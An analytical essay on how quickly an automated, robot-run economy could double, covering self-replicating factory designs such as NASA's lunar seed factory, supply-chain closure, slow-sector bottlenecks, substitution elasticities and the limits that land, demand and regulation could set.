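| Designs for self-copying factories | Whether a set of machines could make one another's parts | How long the copying would take, unless someone has designed every part |

An input-output table can make an industry seem able to double much faster than it can. Suppose 99 per cent of a machinery industry's output is ordinary machines with an own payback time of 0.1 years, and 1 per cent is a special tool with an own payback time of three years. The table merges the two into a payback time of 0.13 years, so the industry seems able to double in about a month. But if every factory needs the special tool in a fixed proportion, the industry would take two years to double. The table is wrong because it treats a dollar's worth of lathes as a substitute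 for a dollar's worth of the special tool.

Merging sectors can also make growth look slower than it is, as it did when Binder reduced the American tables to 45 sectors. And a country's tables can't show what goes into a machine that its factories don't make. ASML assembles its EUV scanners in the Netherlands, so a calculation based on American accounts has to treat a scanner as if it had the same inputs as the chip-making machinery American firms produce.

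A step-by-step design would show the special tool if the designer knew to include it. But for machinery as a whole, even writing the list would be an enormous job, as NASA's team found.

### A factory on the Moon

Von Neumann, who devised the growth model behind Binder's calculations, also proved that a pattern on an abstract grid could copy itself. He sketched a physical version, a robot that drifts among spare parts, picks out the ones it needs and joins them together. The sketch leaves out the supply chain, because the parts are already made. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, nobody ever fully designed this robot, which might have needed hundreds of thousands or even millions of parts.

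In the summer of 1980, a team working for NASA at the University of Santa Clara tried to account for the supply chain. They proposed landing a 100-tonne "seed" factory on the Moon. Its robots would dig up soil, extract metals, cast and finish parts, and assemble them into more machines. A canopy of solar cells would supply the power.

The team assumed, as a trial value, that the factory would copy itself in one year, then estimated that producing 100 tonnes of parts in that time would take 63 to 146 tonnes of machinery. If those masses were right, the factory would take about 8 to 17 months of working time to copy itself. In its growth table, the team counts each working year as two calendar years, presumably because the solar cells would get no light during the two-week lunar night.

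The lower figure can't include an electronics plant. It includes only 137 kilograms for all the machinery that makes parts, while the same table gives 3,000 kilograms for the electronics plant alone, and the *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector* appendix gives 7,000. In a paper on the same design, Freitas and Zachary (1981) call the numbers "only crude estimates" and present the factory as a proof of principle.

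To prove that the factory could make all its own parts, the team would have needed a list of every screw, spring and washer in it. According to the appendix, compiling and analysing such a list would take tens of thousands of hours of work even for a very simple system. The team therefore assumed that a typical part would weigh 0.1 kilograms, so the seed would contain about a million parts. A casting robot that made moulds for 100 parts at a time would have to finish a batch every 52 minutes, or one part every 30 seconds. The team thought this was feasible because most parts would be simple or have a ready-made pattern.

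This average has the same weakness as the dollar averages in input-output tables. It reflects typical parts, such as brackets and bolts, but the parts most likely to delay a factory are unusual ones. For example, the gears in a robot's joints have to be accurate to within micrometres, while plaster casting is accurate only to about a tenth of a millimetre. In the lunar factory, a laser would have had to provide the extra precision.

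### How much of itself can a factory make?

Closure is the share of its own parts that a system can make. Studies that the NASA team consulted suggested that factories in space could make 90 to 96 per cent of what they needed. Writers on the subject call the rest "vitamin parts", by analogy with people, who can reproduce but have to get vitamin C from their food.

Closing the gap is difficult because each new machine has parts of its own that the factory must also make. Freitas and Zachary give a test for whether this process ever ends. It depends on how many new kinds of parts the factory has to add, on average, to make each existing kind. If the factory starts with 1,000 kinds and each requires half a new kind, the next round adds 500, the one after that adds 250, and the list ends at 2,000. With an average of 0.9, the list ends at 10,000, and with 0.99 it reaches 100,000. If the average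 is one or more, the list never ends. A small error in this average can therefore change the size of the factory tenfold.

The world's factories as a group must already pass this test, since they make one another's machines. But NASA's team did not know how small an economy could be and still make everything it contained. Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit came close to full closure for its product, turning ore, coal and rubber from the company's own mines and plantations into cars. Making every part of the plant itself would have been much harder.

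NASA's team did calculate closure for raw materials. For each element, the amount of lunar soil needed per kilogram of product is

R = O / (E × I)

where O is the element's share of the product, I is its share of the soil, and E is the fraction that the factory recovers, which they took to be 0.93. Lunar soil is 13.2 per cent iron, so a product that is half iron needs about 4 kilograms of soil per kilogram. Copper makes up only 14 parts per million of the soil, so if the product also contained 1 per cent copper, it would need about 750 kilograms. The scarcest element sets the total, because a factory that processes enough soil to get its copper also has more than enough iron.

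| Materials in the product | Number of elements | Soil for full closure (kg per kg of product) |
|---|---|---|
| Mix used by American industry | 84 | 2,984 |
| Simplified mix based on American consumption | 28 | 1,631 |
| The lunar factory | 18 | 45 |

In all three cases, the factory could get more than 90 per cent of its mass from 2 to 14 kilograms of soil. Nearly all the digging is for the last few per cent. These ratios don't apply on Earth, which has concentrated ores, but they show how much a redesign might achieve. Using 18 elements where American industry used 84 cut the soil requirement by a factor of 66. It is unclear whether good chips and motors could be made from so few elements.

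Electronics were the first thing designers chose to import. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle quote Friedman, who says that making a few ounces of chips takes many tons of equipment. For a lunar factory, it is better to ship the chips than the equipment, since the main expense is launching mass from Earth. Friedman calculates that 96 per cent closure, meaning the factory makes 96 per cent of its own mass, would cut the mass shipped by a factor of 25.

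An automated economy on Earth has no outside supplier, so this way of measuring closure is misleading. The missing 4 per cent could contain all the chips, ball bearings and precision instruments, which are the parts in doubt. The sources agree, but they aren't independent, because Freitas edited the NASA report and co-wrote both the 1981 paper and the later book.

### The last 5 per cent has to double too

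Suppose a 100-tonne factory can copy itself every 16 days, but can make only 95 tonnes of each copy and has to buy the other 5. The supplier delivers 5 tonnes in the first 16 days, when there is one factory to copy. In the tenth doubling, 512 factories are each building a copy, and the supplier has to deliver 2,560 tonnes in 16 days.

If the supplier could still deliver only 5 tonnes every 16 days, the owner could add only one factory per delivery. After 160 days there would be 11 factories instead of 1,024. If the supplier doubled its output once a year, then in the long run the factories could also double only once a year.

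Reducing the bought share only briefly delays the point at which the supplier limits growth. If the owner cut the share from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, the same deliveries would supply five times as many factories. That would allow about 2.3 more doublings, or 37 days of growth, before the supplier's output became the limit again. Even Friedman's factor of 25 would delay the limit by only about 74 days.

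NASA's team recognised this problem. They wanted designers to check whether a factory could make all of its parts, make enough of them, and make them fast enough. They called the last check throughput closure. If a factory failed it, the designer could change the machine or allow more time for copying. The team never carried out this check on a full parts list, so their study doesn't show how fast such a factory could grow.

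### What can algae tell us about robots?

The fastest algae double every couple of hours in good conditions, so a complicated system can evidently copy itself quickly. An algal cell contains thousands of kinds of molecules, including the ones that build the others, so its internal supply chain is long and full of loops.

The introduction to 80,000 Hours' podcast interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)* suggests that a few months "could be a conservative estimate" of how long a machine economy would take to copy all its components, since some complex organisms reproduce in days. Davidson and Hadshar prefer to compare robots with animals that have brains. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks.

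Flies and rats are a flawed comparison because they eat ready-made food. A rat colony can double in six weeks only if something else grows its grain, and that figure leaves out the time needed to expand the fields. A sector's own payback time similarly assumes that its suppliers can keep up. Algae are a fairer comparison because they build themselves from light, air, water and minerals.

But algae get their speed from features that a factory lacks. A cell makes all its proteins with one kind of molecular machine and about 20 basic ingredients, and it is so small that its parts meet by drifting through water. No similar process can grind a steel bearing or wind a copper coil. Binder also points out that algae can't generate electricity, hold a large, rigid shape or move energy over long distances. Biology therefore weakens the argument that complex things must copy themselves slowly, but we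 can't use it to estimate how fast robots or chips could multiply.

Machines as small as cells might avoid some of these problems. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes a molecular arm designed by the engineer Eric Drexler, with about 50 parts and 4 million atoms. If it placed a million atoms a second, it would handle its own mass in four seconds. Nobody has built one, and the four seconds don't include the time needed to make the molecules it would use or the computer that would control it.

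### Only energy has had a redesign

Binder redesigned the solar farm before he estimated how fast it could double. Without counting delays, his version would double about thirty times as fast as solar power could with 2017 methods.

Most figures for machinery describe equipment that manufacturers designed to be cheap over a long working life. Even with free energy, an economy using that equipment would have to grow roughly ten times as fast to keep up with the new solar farm. Solar power has already improved by more than that on paper. So today's machinery being slower than a future solar farm is weak evidence that redesigned machinery would be slower too.

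A redesign might also achieve much less for machinery, since engineers can't make a machine tool thinner the way they can a solar panel. The lunar factory and Feynman's Autofac seem to be the closest anyone has come to designing machinery for fast copying, but NASA's team assumed the factory's copying time, and Feynman left the electronics to outside suppliers.

An engineer could make progress without listing every part in the economy. Gear grinders, lathes, furnaces and bearing plants need one another's products, and a few dozen plants might cover most of that loop, about as many as Binder needed for solar power. The engineer would fill in a small version of T with the hours each machine spends making parts for the others. Even this partial table would give an upper limit for that design. Doing the same for chip tools would be harder because ASML and its suppliers keep many of the details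 secret.

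## Could the economy grow around a slow sector?

A slow sector limits growth only while each unit of output needs a fixed amount of its product. Suppose chip production doubles once a year and nobody can speed it up. If every robot, truck and power converter always needs the same number of chips, the economy can't double faster than once a year either. But suppose engineers also halve the number of chips per unit of output every year. After one year, there are twice as many chips and each supports twice as much output, so output can be four times as large, which is equivalent to doubling every six months.

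In general, an economy's output can grow at the slow sector's growth rate plus the rate at which use of that sector's product per unit of output falls. Here both rates are 0.69 per year, so output can grow at 1.39 per year.

Savings like these run out, though. If a robot starts with 64 chips, six halvings bring it down to one, and after that a single chip would have to control several robots. It is therefore safer to think of a total possible saving than of a rate that lasts forever. If use per unit can fall by a factor F in all, the saving keeps the slow sector from limiting growth for a time of

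ln(F) / (g − s)

where g is the rate at which the rest of the economy could grow and s is the rate of the slow sector. For a tenfold saving, this gives:

| The rest of the economy could double every | The slow sector doubles every | A tenfold saving lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 2 years | 6.6 years |
| 4 months | Year | 20 months |
| 16 days | Month | just under 4 months |
| 16 days | Year | 56 days |

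A way around a slow sector only has to last as long as the growth does, and an economy that doubled every 16 days would run out of room within months. Solar panels on all the world's land would allow only a little over eight doublings, and 56 days would be long enough for three and a half of them.

### Substitutes and stockpiles

Builders can also replace a slow product altogether, using aluminium instead of copper or older chips instead of advanced ones. Even a poor substitute may be good enough. If a slow part makes up 2 per cent of the cost of new capital and its substitute costs five times as much, the total cost rises by 8 per cent and growth falls by about 7 per cent.

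However, if all motor makers switched to a different magnet at once, its suppliers would have to expand many times over and might become the slow sector themselves. Engineers would also have to redesign and test every product that used the old magnet. If the economy doubled every 16 days, six months of testing would span more than eleven doublings, so the substitute would have to be ready before growth reached that speed.

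A stockpile helps for less time than its size suggests. Suppose builders have stored ten years' worth of a slow product, its production stays flat, and the rest of the economy doubles every 16 days. The stockpile would last about four months. A stockpile twice as large would last only 16 days longer, because each doubling uses roughly as much as all the earlier ones together.

Builders can also buy supplies that would otherwise go to other buyers, as AI companies do with advanced wafers, but only until they are buying the whole supply. Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers at the start of a build-out, which would make physical goods more expensive at first.

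### Equipment that wears out sooner

An economy that doubles every year grows more than a billionfold over the life of a 30-year machine. The machine therefore does nearly all of its work when it is a negligible part of the economy, so its builder would have done better to make it cheaper and less durable.

At today's interest rates, firms often benefit from paying extra for a machine that lasts longer. At 5 per cent interest, a dollar tied up in a machine costs five cents a year. In an economy growing at 0.8 per year, the same dollar costs 80 cents a year, so a longer life is worth the extra price less often.

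Replacing failed equipment adds little to factories' work unless the equipment's lifetime is close to the economy's doubling time. If equipment fails after five doublings, factories have to make about 3 per cent more of it than if it never failed. If it fails after two doublings, they have to make a third more, and if it fails after one, twice as much.

The savings from building equipment with a shorter life depend on what the equipment does. A foundation has to carry its full load from the first day, however short its intended life, and a power line has to carry its full current. A gear that only has to last a year still needs accurate teeth, and grinding takes a long time because the teeth must be accurate.

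Binder estimates the possible savings in the third part of his series. For each kind of building and equipment, Claude, an AI model, listed the main components, judged which ones could be lighter, and picked a single number as the ceiling on how much the capital cost could fall. These ceilings are engineering estimates with no measurements behind them. Binder calls the individual numbers ballpark figures but trusts the total more, because most kinds of capital have a core that designers can't shrink much. If costs fell by the full estimated amounts, growth would rise from 0.68 per year to just under 0.85, with about half of the gain coming from buildings.

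### How fast could the economy grow with known methods?

The same part of the series examines how fast the whole economy could grow if it changed its production recipes but used only methods that exist or once existed. The starting point is a growth rate of 0.68 per year, for the 2017 American economy with robots in place of workers, machines running around the clock, and construction as fast as the best builders have achieved.

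Removing the purchases that firms make only because they employ people, such as offices, raises growth to 0.88. Binder is more confident in this change than in the others.

Binder next considers better management. In a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile gets roughly 50 per cent more output from the same inputs than an average plant. Studies attribute about a third of the spread between plants to management, research, spending on computers and workers' education, and he assumes that AI could close that part of the gap. He also assumes a 10 per cent improvement outside manufacturing. The effect on growth is modest because he counts half the improvement as saved labour, which is already cheap in an automated economy.

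Cheap labour would also change the mix of inputs that sectors use. Binder estimates that robots and computers would do a worker's job for about 8 per cent of today's wage, so firms would use more of them and fewer specialised machines. In his calculation, half of all sectors cut their ordinary equipment per unit of output by more than half, and half more than double their use of robots and computers. He warns against taking this too seriously, because the calculation uses studies of how firms responded to small wage changes to predict how they would respond to a collapse in wages.

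Older production recipes provide a check on whether factories can work with less equipment. A steel mill in 1947 had many more workers than a modern one but much less machinery per tonne of steel. Rising wages made this method expensive, but its low need for machinery is an advantage when robots do the work. Binder found that, if labour were free, the American economy's maximum growth rate would have more than halved since 1947.

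To see what the older methods could add, he treated the economies of 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017 as five islands. The 2017 island supplies robots and computers to the others, and the islands trade goods that have changed little, such as aluminium and electricity. A computer program picks the cheapest source of each good. An island can't mix methods from different years within an industry, so a 1972 aluminium smelter has to rely on construction and law firms from 1972 too.

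Only 97 of the 398 sectors make products that Binder could compare across the years. The program gets most heavy industrial goods from the oldest islands and most machinery from 1987. The combined results, all with fast construction, are:

| Changes to the recipes | Growth rate (per year) | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 12 |
| Nothing for human workers | 0.88 | 9.5 |
| The same, plus older recipes for goods compared in tonnes or kilowatt-hours | 1.12 | 7.4 |
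| Nothing for human workers, better management, lighter capital and more labour | 1.28 to 1.41 | 5.9 to 6.5 |
| Nothing for human workers, better management, lighter capital and older recipes for all 97 sectors | 1.69 to 1.84 | 4.5 to 4.9 |

Binder's central estimate is 1 to 2 per year, a doubling time of four to eight months. The 1.12 is the better supported of the figures that use older recipes, because a tonne of aluminium in 1947 was much the same as one today. The last row also compares some machinery by its inflation-adjusted value, and a dollar's worth of machine tools from 1987 may not do the same work as a dollar's worth from 2017. Binder didn't recalculate the slowdown from poorer ores for these recipes.

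The results weaken the case that today's recipes are the best an automated economy could do. They are weaker evidence about the sectors most in doubt, because no older economy had a recipe for robots or modern computers. Even at 2 per year, the economy would grow only about an eighth as fast as Binder's redesigned solar power system. He thinks known methods can't take it much further.

Closing the rest of the gap would take new technology. Binder expects AI minds to far outnumber human ones within a few doublings, and their inventions to transform production. But prototypes must still be built and tested. If a new process takes a year to develop, an economy that doubles every year would double once before the process is ready, while one that doubles every 16 days would double about 23 times, far more than the Earth has room for. New technology could gradually speed up a slow economy, but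 one that doubles every two weeks would need most of its inventions in advance.

### Why output follows the scarcest input

Economists who doubt that growth could speed up so much often point to how hard it is to replace one input with another. They measure this by the elasticity of substitution. If chips become 1 per cent more expensive relative to motors, and firms then use 0.3 per cent fewer chips per motor, the elasticity is 0.3. If the elasticity is zero, firms use chips and motors in the same ratio whatever their relative price.

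The economy can do without an input entirely if the elasticity of substitution between inputs is above one, but if it is below one, each unit of output needs a minimum amount of every input, however plentiful the others become.

For example, suppose a slow input S accounts for 2 per cent of costs, and a fast input F stands for everything else. With an elasticity of 0.5, a standard formula gives output as

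Y = 1 / (0.98/F + 0.02/S)

Both inputs and output start at 1. If S stays at 1 while F grows without limit, the first term in the brackets goes to zero and output approaches 50, so the economy can't grow more than fiftyfold without more of S. If S keeps growing, output eventually grows at the same rate as S.

The answer depends heavily on the elasticity. The middle columns below show the most that output could grow if one input stayed fixed and everything else became unlimited. This is also the most that the economy could reduce its use of that input per unit of output. The last column shows how long, at most, this saving could keep a sector that doubles yearly from limiting an economy that doubles every 16 days.

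| Elasticity | Input starts at 10% of costs | Input starts at 2% of costs | Longest delay for the 2% input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 times | 1 times | None |
| 0.3 | 2.7 times | 5.4 times | 40 days |
| 0.5 | 10 times | 50 times | 3 months |
| 0.7 | 215 times | 9,200 times | 7 months |

Nobody seems to have measured the elasticity between inputs such as gear grinders and electric motors. Most estimates are for capital and labour, and range from about 0.3 to 0.9. The table also leaves out inventions that get more out of an input, such as a chip that does the work of two.

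### When people are the slow input

Jones and Tonetti (2026) apply this reasoning to AI in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. In their model, output needs many tasks, each of which can be done by either people or machines. They call these tasks weak links, because total output can't exceed what the scarcest one allows. They use an elasticity of 0.3.

Suppose AI did an unlimited amount of work, at no cost, in tasks that account for a third of GDP. Jones and Tonetti calculate that GDP would rise by only about 18 per cent, because the other tasks would still limit output. Software is about 2 per cent of GDP, and an unlimited supply of it would raise GDP by less than 1 per cent.

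The history of computing strongly supports this argument. Chips have about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, and firms now use them almost everywhere. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share of income should have risen enormously. Instead, the share of American business income that goes to computers fell from 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent. Computing became so cheap that firms spend a smaller share of their income on it and a larger share on scarcer inputs.

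History also suggests that improving machines isn't enough unless they take over more tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while existing machines kept improving, at least 87 per cent of the productivity growth since then would have been lost. This estimate is less reliable than it looks, because they used ChatGPT to estimate how much of each task machines did over time. If automation went only half as fast as ChatGPT's answers imply, the estimated gap between the annual improvement rates of machines and people falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1.

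The paper's projections depend on how quickly machines take over the remaining tasks. If AI continues the historical pattern, incomes in 2060 are only 13 per cent higher than if growth had stayed constant. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 per cent a year by 2040. Incomes in the model then become infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. The paper is preliminary, so the numbers may change.

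The 18 per cent and 13 per cent figures describe an economy in which people still do essential work, so they don't apply to a fully automated one. Jones and Tonetti find that growth explodes once machines do every task, because output then depends only on capital, which the economy can make more of.

Even before that point, growth depends heavily on whether people can move to the remaining tasks. The 18 per cent figure is based on people staying where they are. *Explosive growth from AI automation* uses a formula that moves all the freed resources to the remaining tasks. With the same elasticity, GDP would then rise by about 78 per cent. Binder makes a similar point about an economy that needs people for one task in 20. If all workers moved to that task, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more of them. Engineers would then have more than four years to automate the last task if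 the economy doubled yearly, but only about ten weeks if it doubled every 16 days.

The arithmetic of scarce inputs still applies under full automation, because it doesn't matter whether a person or a machine supplies the scarce input. But robots can build more chip plants, so a slow machine industry can expand, whereas the number of workers is fixed. Binder's calculation of annual doubling already assumes no substitution (an elasticity of zero), and growth is still fast because every sector can expand. Weak links would therefore slow an automated economy only to the extent that some essential sector remained slow even with all the steel, robots and electricity it could use.

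### Are there inputs that nobody can make more of?

*Explosive growth from AI automation* considers nine objections to rapid growth. One of them, which would apply even if machines did everything, is that some inputs, such as land and sunlight, can't grow with investment, and that physical capital may take time to expand however much money is available.

Erdil and Besiroglu first use history to estimate the chance of a new bottleneck. Economic growth has become about 30 times faster since the agricultural era, and one major new bottleneck appeared along the way, when population stopped keeping pace with output. From this single case, a simple statistical rule gives a 40 per cent chance that another would appear before growth sped up tenfold. They then lower that estimate because today's economy seems able to expand labour and capital together without much loss of efficiency.

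They conclude that output could grow at least a hundredfold before land or energy ran short. The Earth receives roughly a thousand times as much solar energy as people use, and towns and other built-up areas cover only about 1.5 per cent of habitable land. On physical capital, they point out that China's economy sustained growth of about 10 per cent a year and at times reached 15 per cent. Explosive growth, as they define it, requires 30 per cent a year, only twice that peak. They think bottlenecks in such inputs are unlikely to prevent it.

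This conclusion seems reasonable for growth at their threshold, which would double output every 2.6 years. It is much weaker evidence about Binder's doubling every 16 days. A hundredfold expansion would take about 17 years at their threshold but only three and a half months at Binder's speed. Binder's economy would also grow about 500 times as fast as today's world economy, rather than ten times as fast. The same statistical rule would then put the chance of meeting a new bottleneck at about 64 per cent instead of 40. One past case can't support a precise number, but the risk must rise with the size of the jump.

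### How much growth would people want or allow?

People could slow growth before any sector reached its technical limit by choosing to consume more and reinvest less. But on Binder's figures, an economy that reinvests half of its output still doubles every 20 months, as do the goods that people receive.

Demand would take some time to satisfy. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or a little over three doublings. That would take more than three years at one doubling a year, but less than two months at 16 days each. After that, owners would need another reason to keep building, such as military power or more computing.

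Some people may also want a human teacher, therapist or chess champion, however good the machines are. Erdil and Besiroglu think such preferences might cover 5 to 10 per cent of today's tasks, and they consider this a weak objection to explosive growth. The objection matters even less for physical output, because a machine-tool factory doesn't depend on these services.

Regulation could have a larger effect. Governments could restrict the training of large AI models, require people to supervise AI in courts and hospitals, or limit the data that developers may use. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that such rules would last for decades when people could profit from breaking them. They compare AI to the machinery of the Industrial Revolution. England banned the export of machines and the emigration of skilled workers from the 1780s to the 1840s, but smugglers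 took both abroad, and Parliament eventually repealed the bans.

The English bans aimed to keep a technology inside one country, which is harder than slowing construction at a particular site. Rules also don't have to last for decades to prevent a two-week doubling. A fixed yearly allowance of land, for example, would end exponential growth however fast the factories were. Suppose governments released enough land each year for solar farms that could supply the world's present energy use, an area nearly the size of Texas. Energy supply would double in the first year, but the next doubling would take two years and the one after that four, because the same area would be added each year to a larger total.

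The input-output calculations can't predict which of these choices people would make. That is one reason to agree with Grilo that they provide little evidence of how likely an industrial explosion is. Binder argues separately that restraint would be unstable. If one American state banned the robots, the factories would move to another. If the United States gave them up and China didn't, China would soon have a vastly larger industrial base. Even if both agreed to stop, they would have to keep every other country from getting robots, and each would still gain by breaking the agreement. Forethought also expects huge incentives for growth, since cheap physical labour could relieve hunger and disease.

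Competition would probably lead some country to choose fast growth, but it is a weaker reason to expect any country to grow as fast as possible. The pressure does increase with speed. If two countries started at the same size, and one doubled every year and the other every 16 days, the slower one would be a hundredth of its rival's size in under four months. But by then the rival would have doubled nearly seven times. If it had started with the world's average energy use per unit area, solar panels would cover more than a third of its land, and its own citizens might have stopped the expansion well before that.
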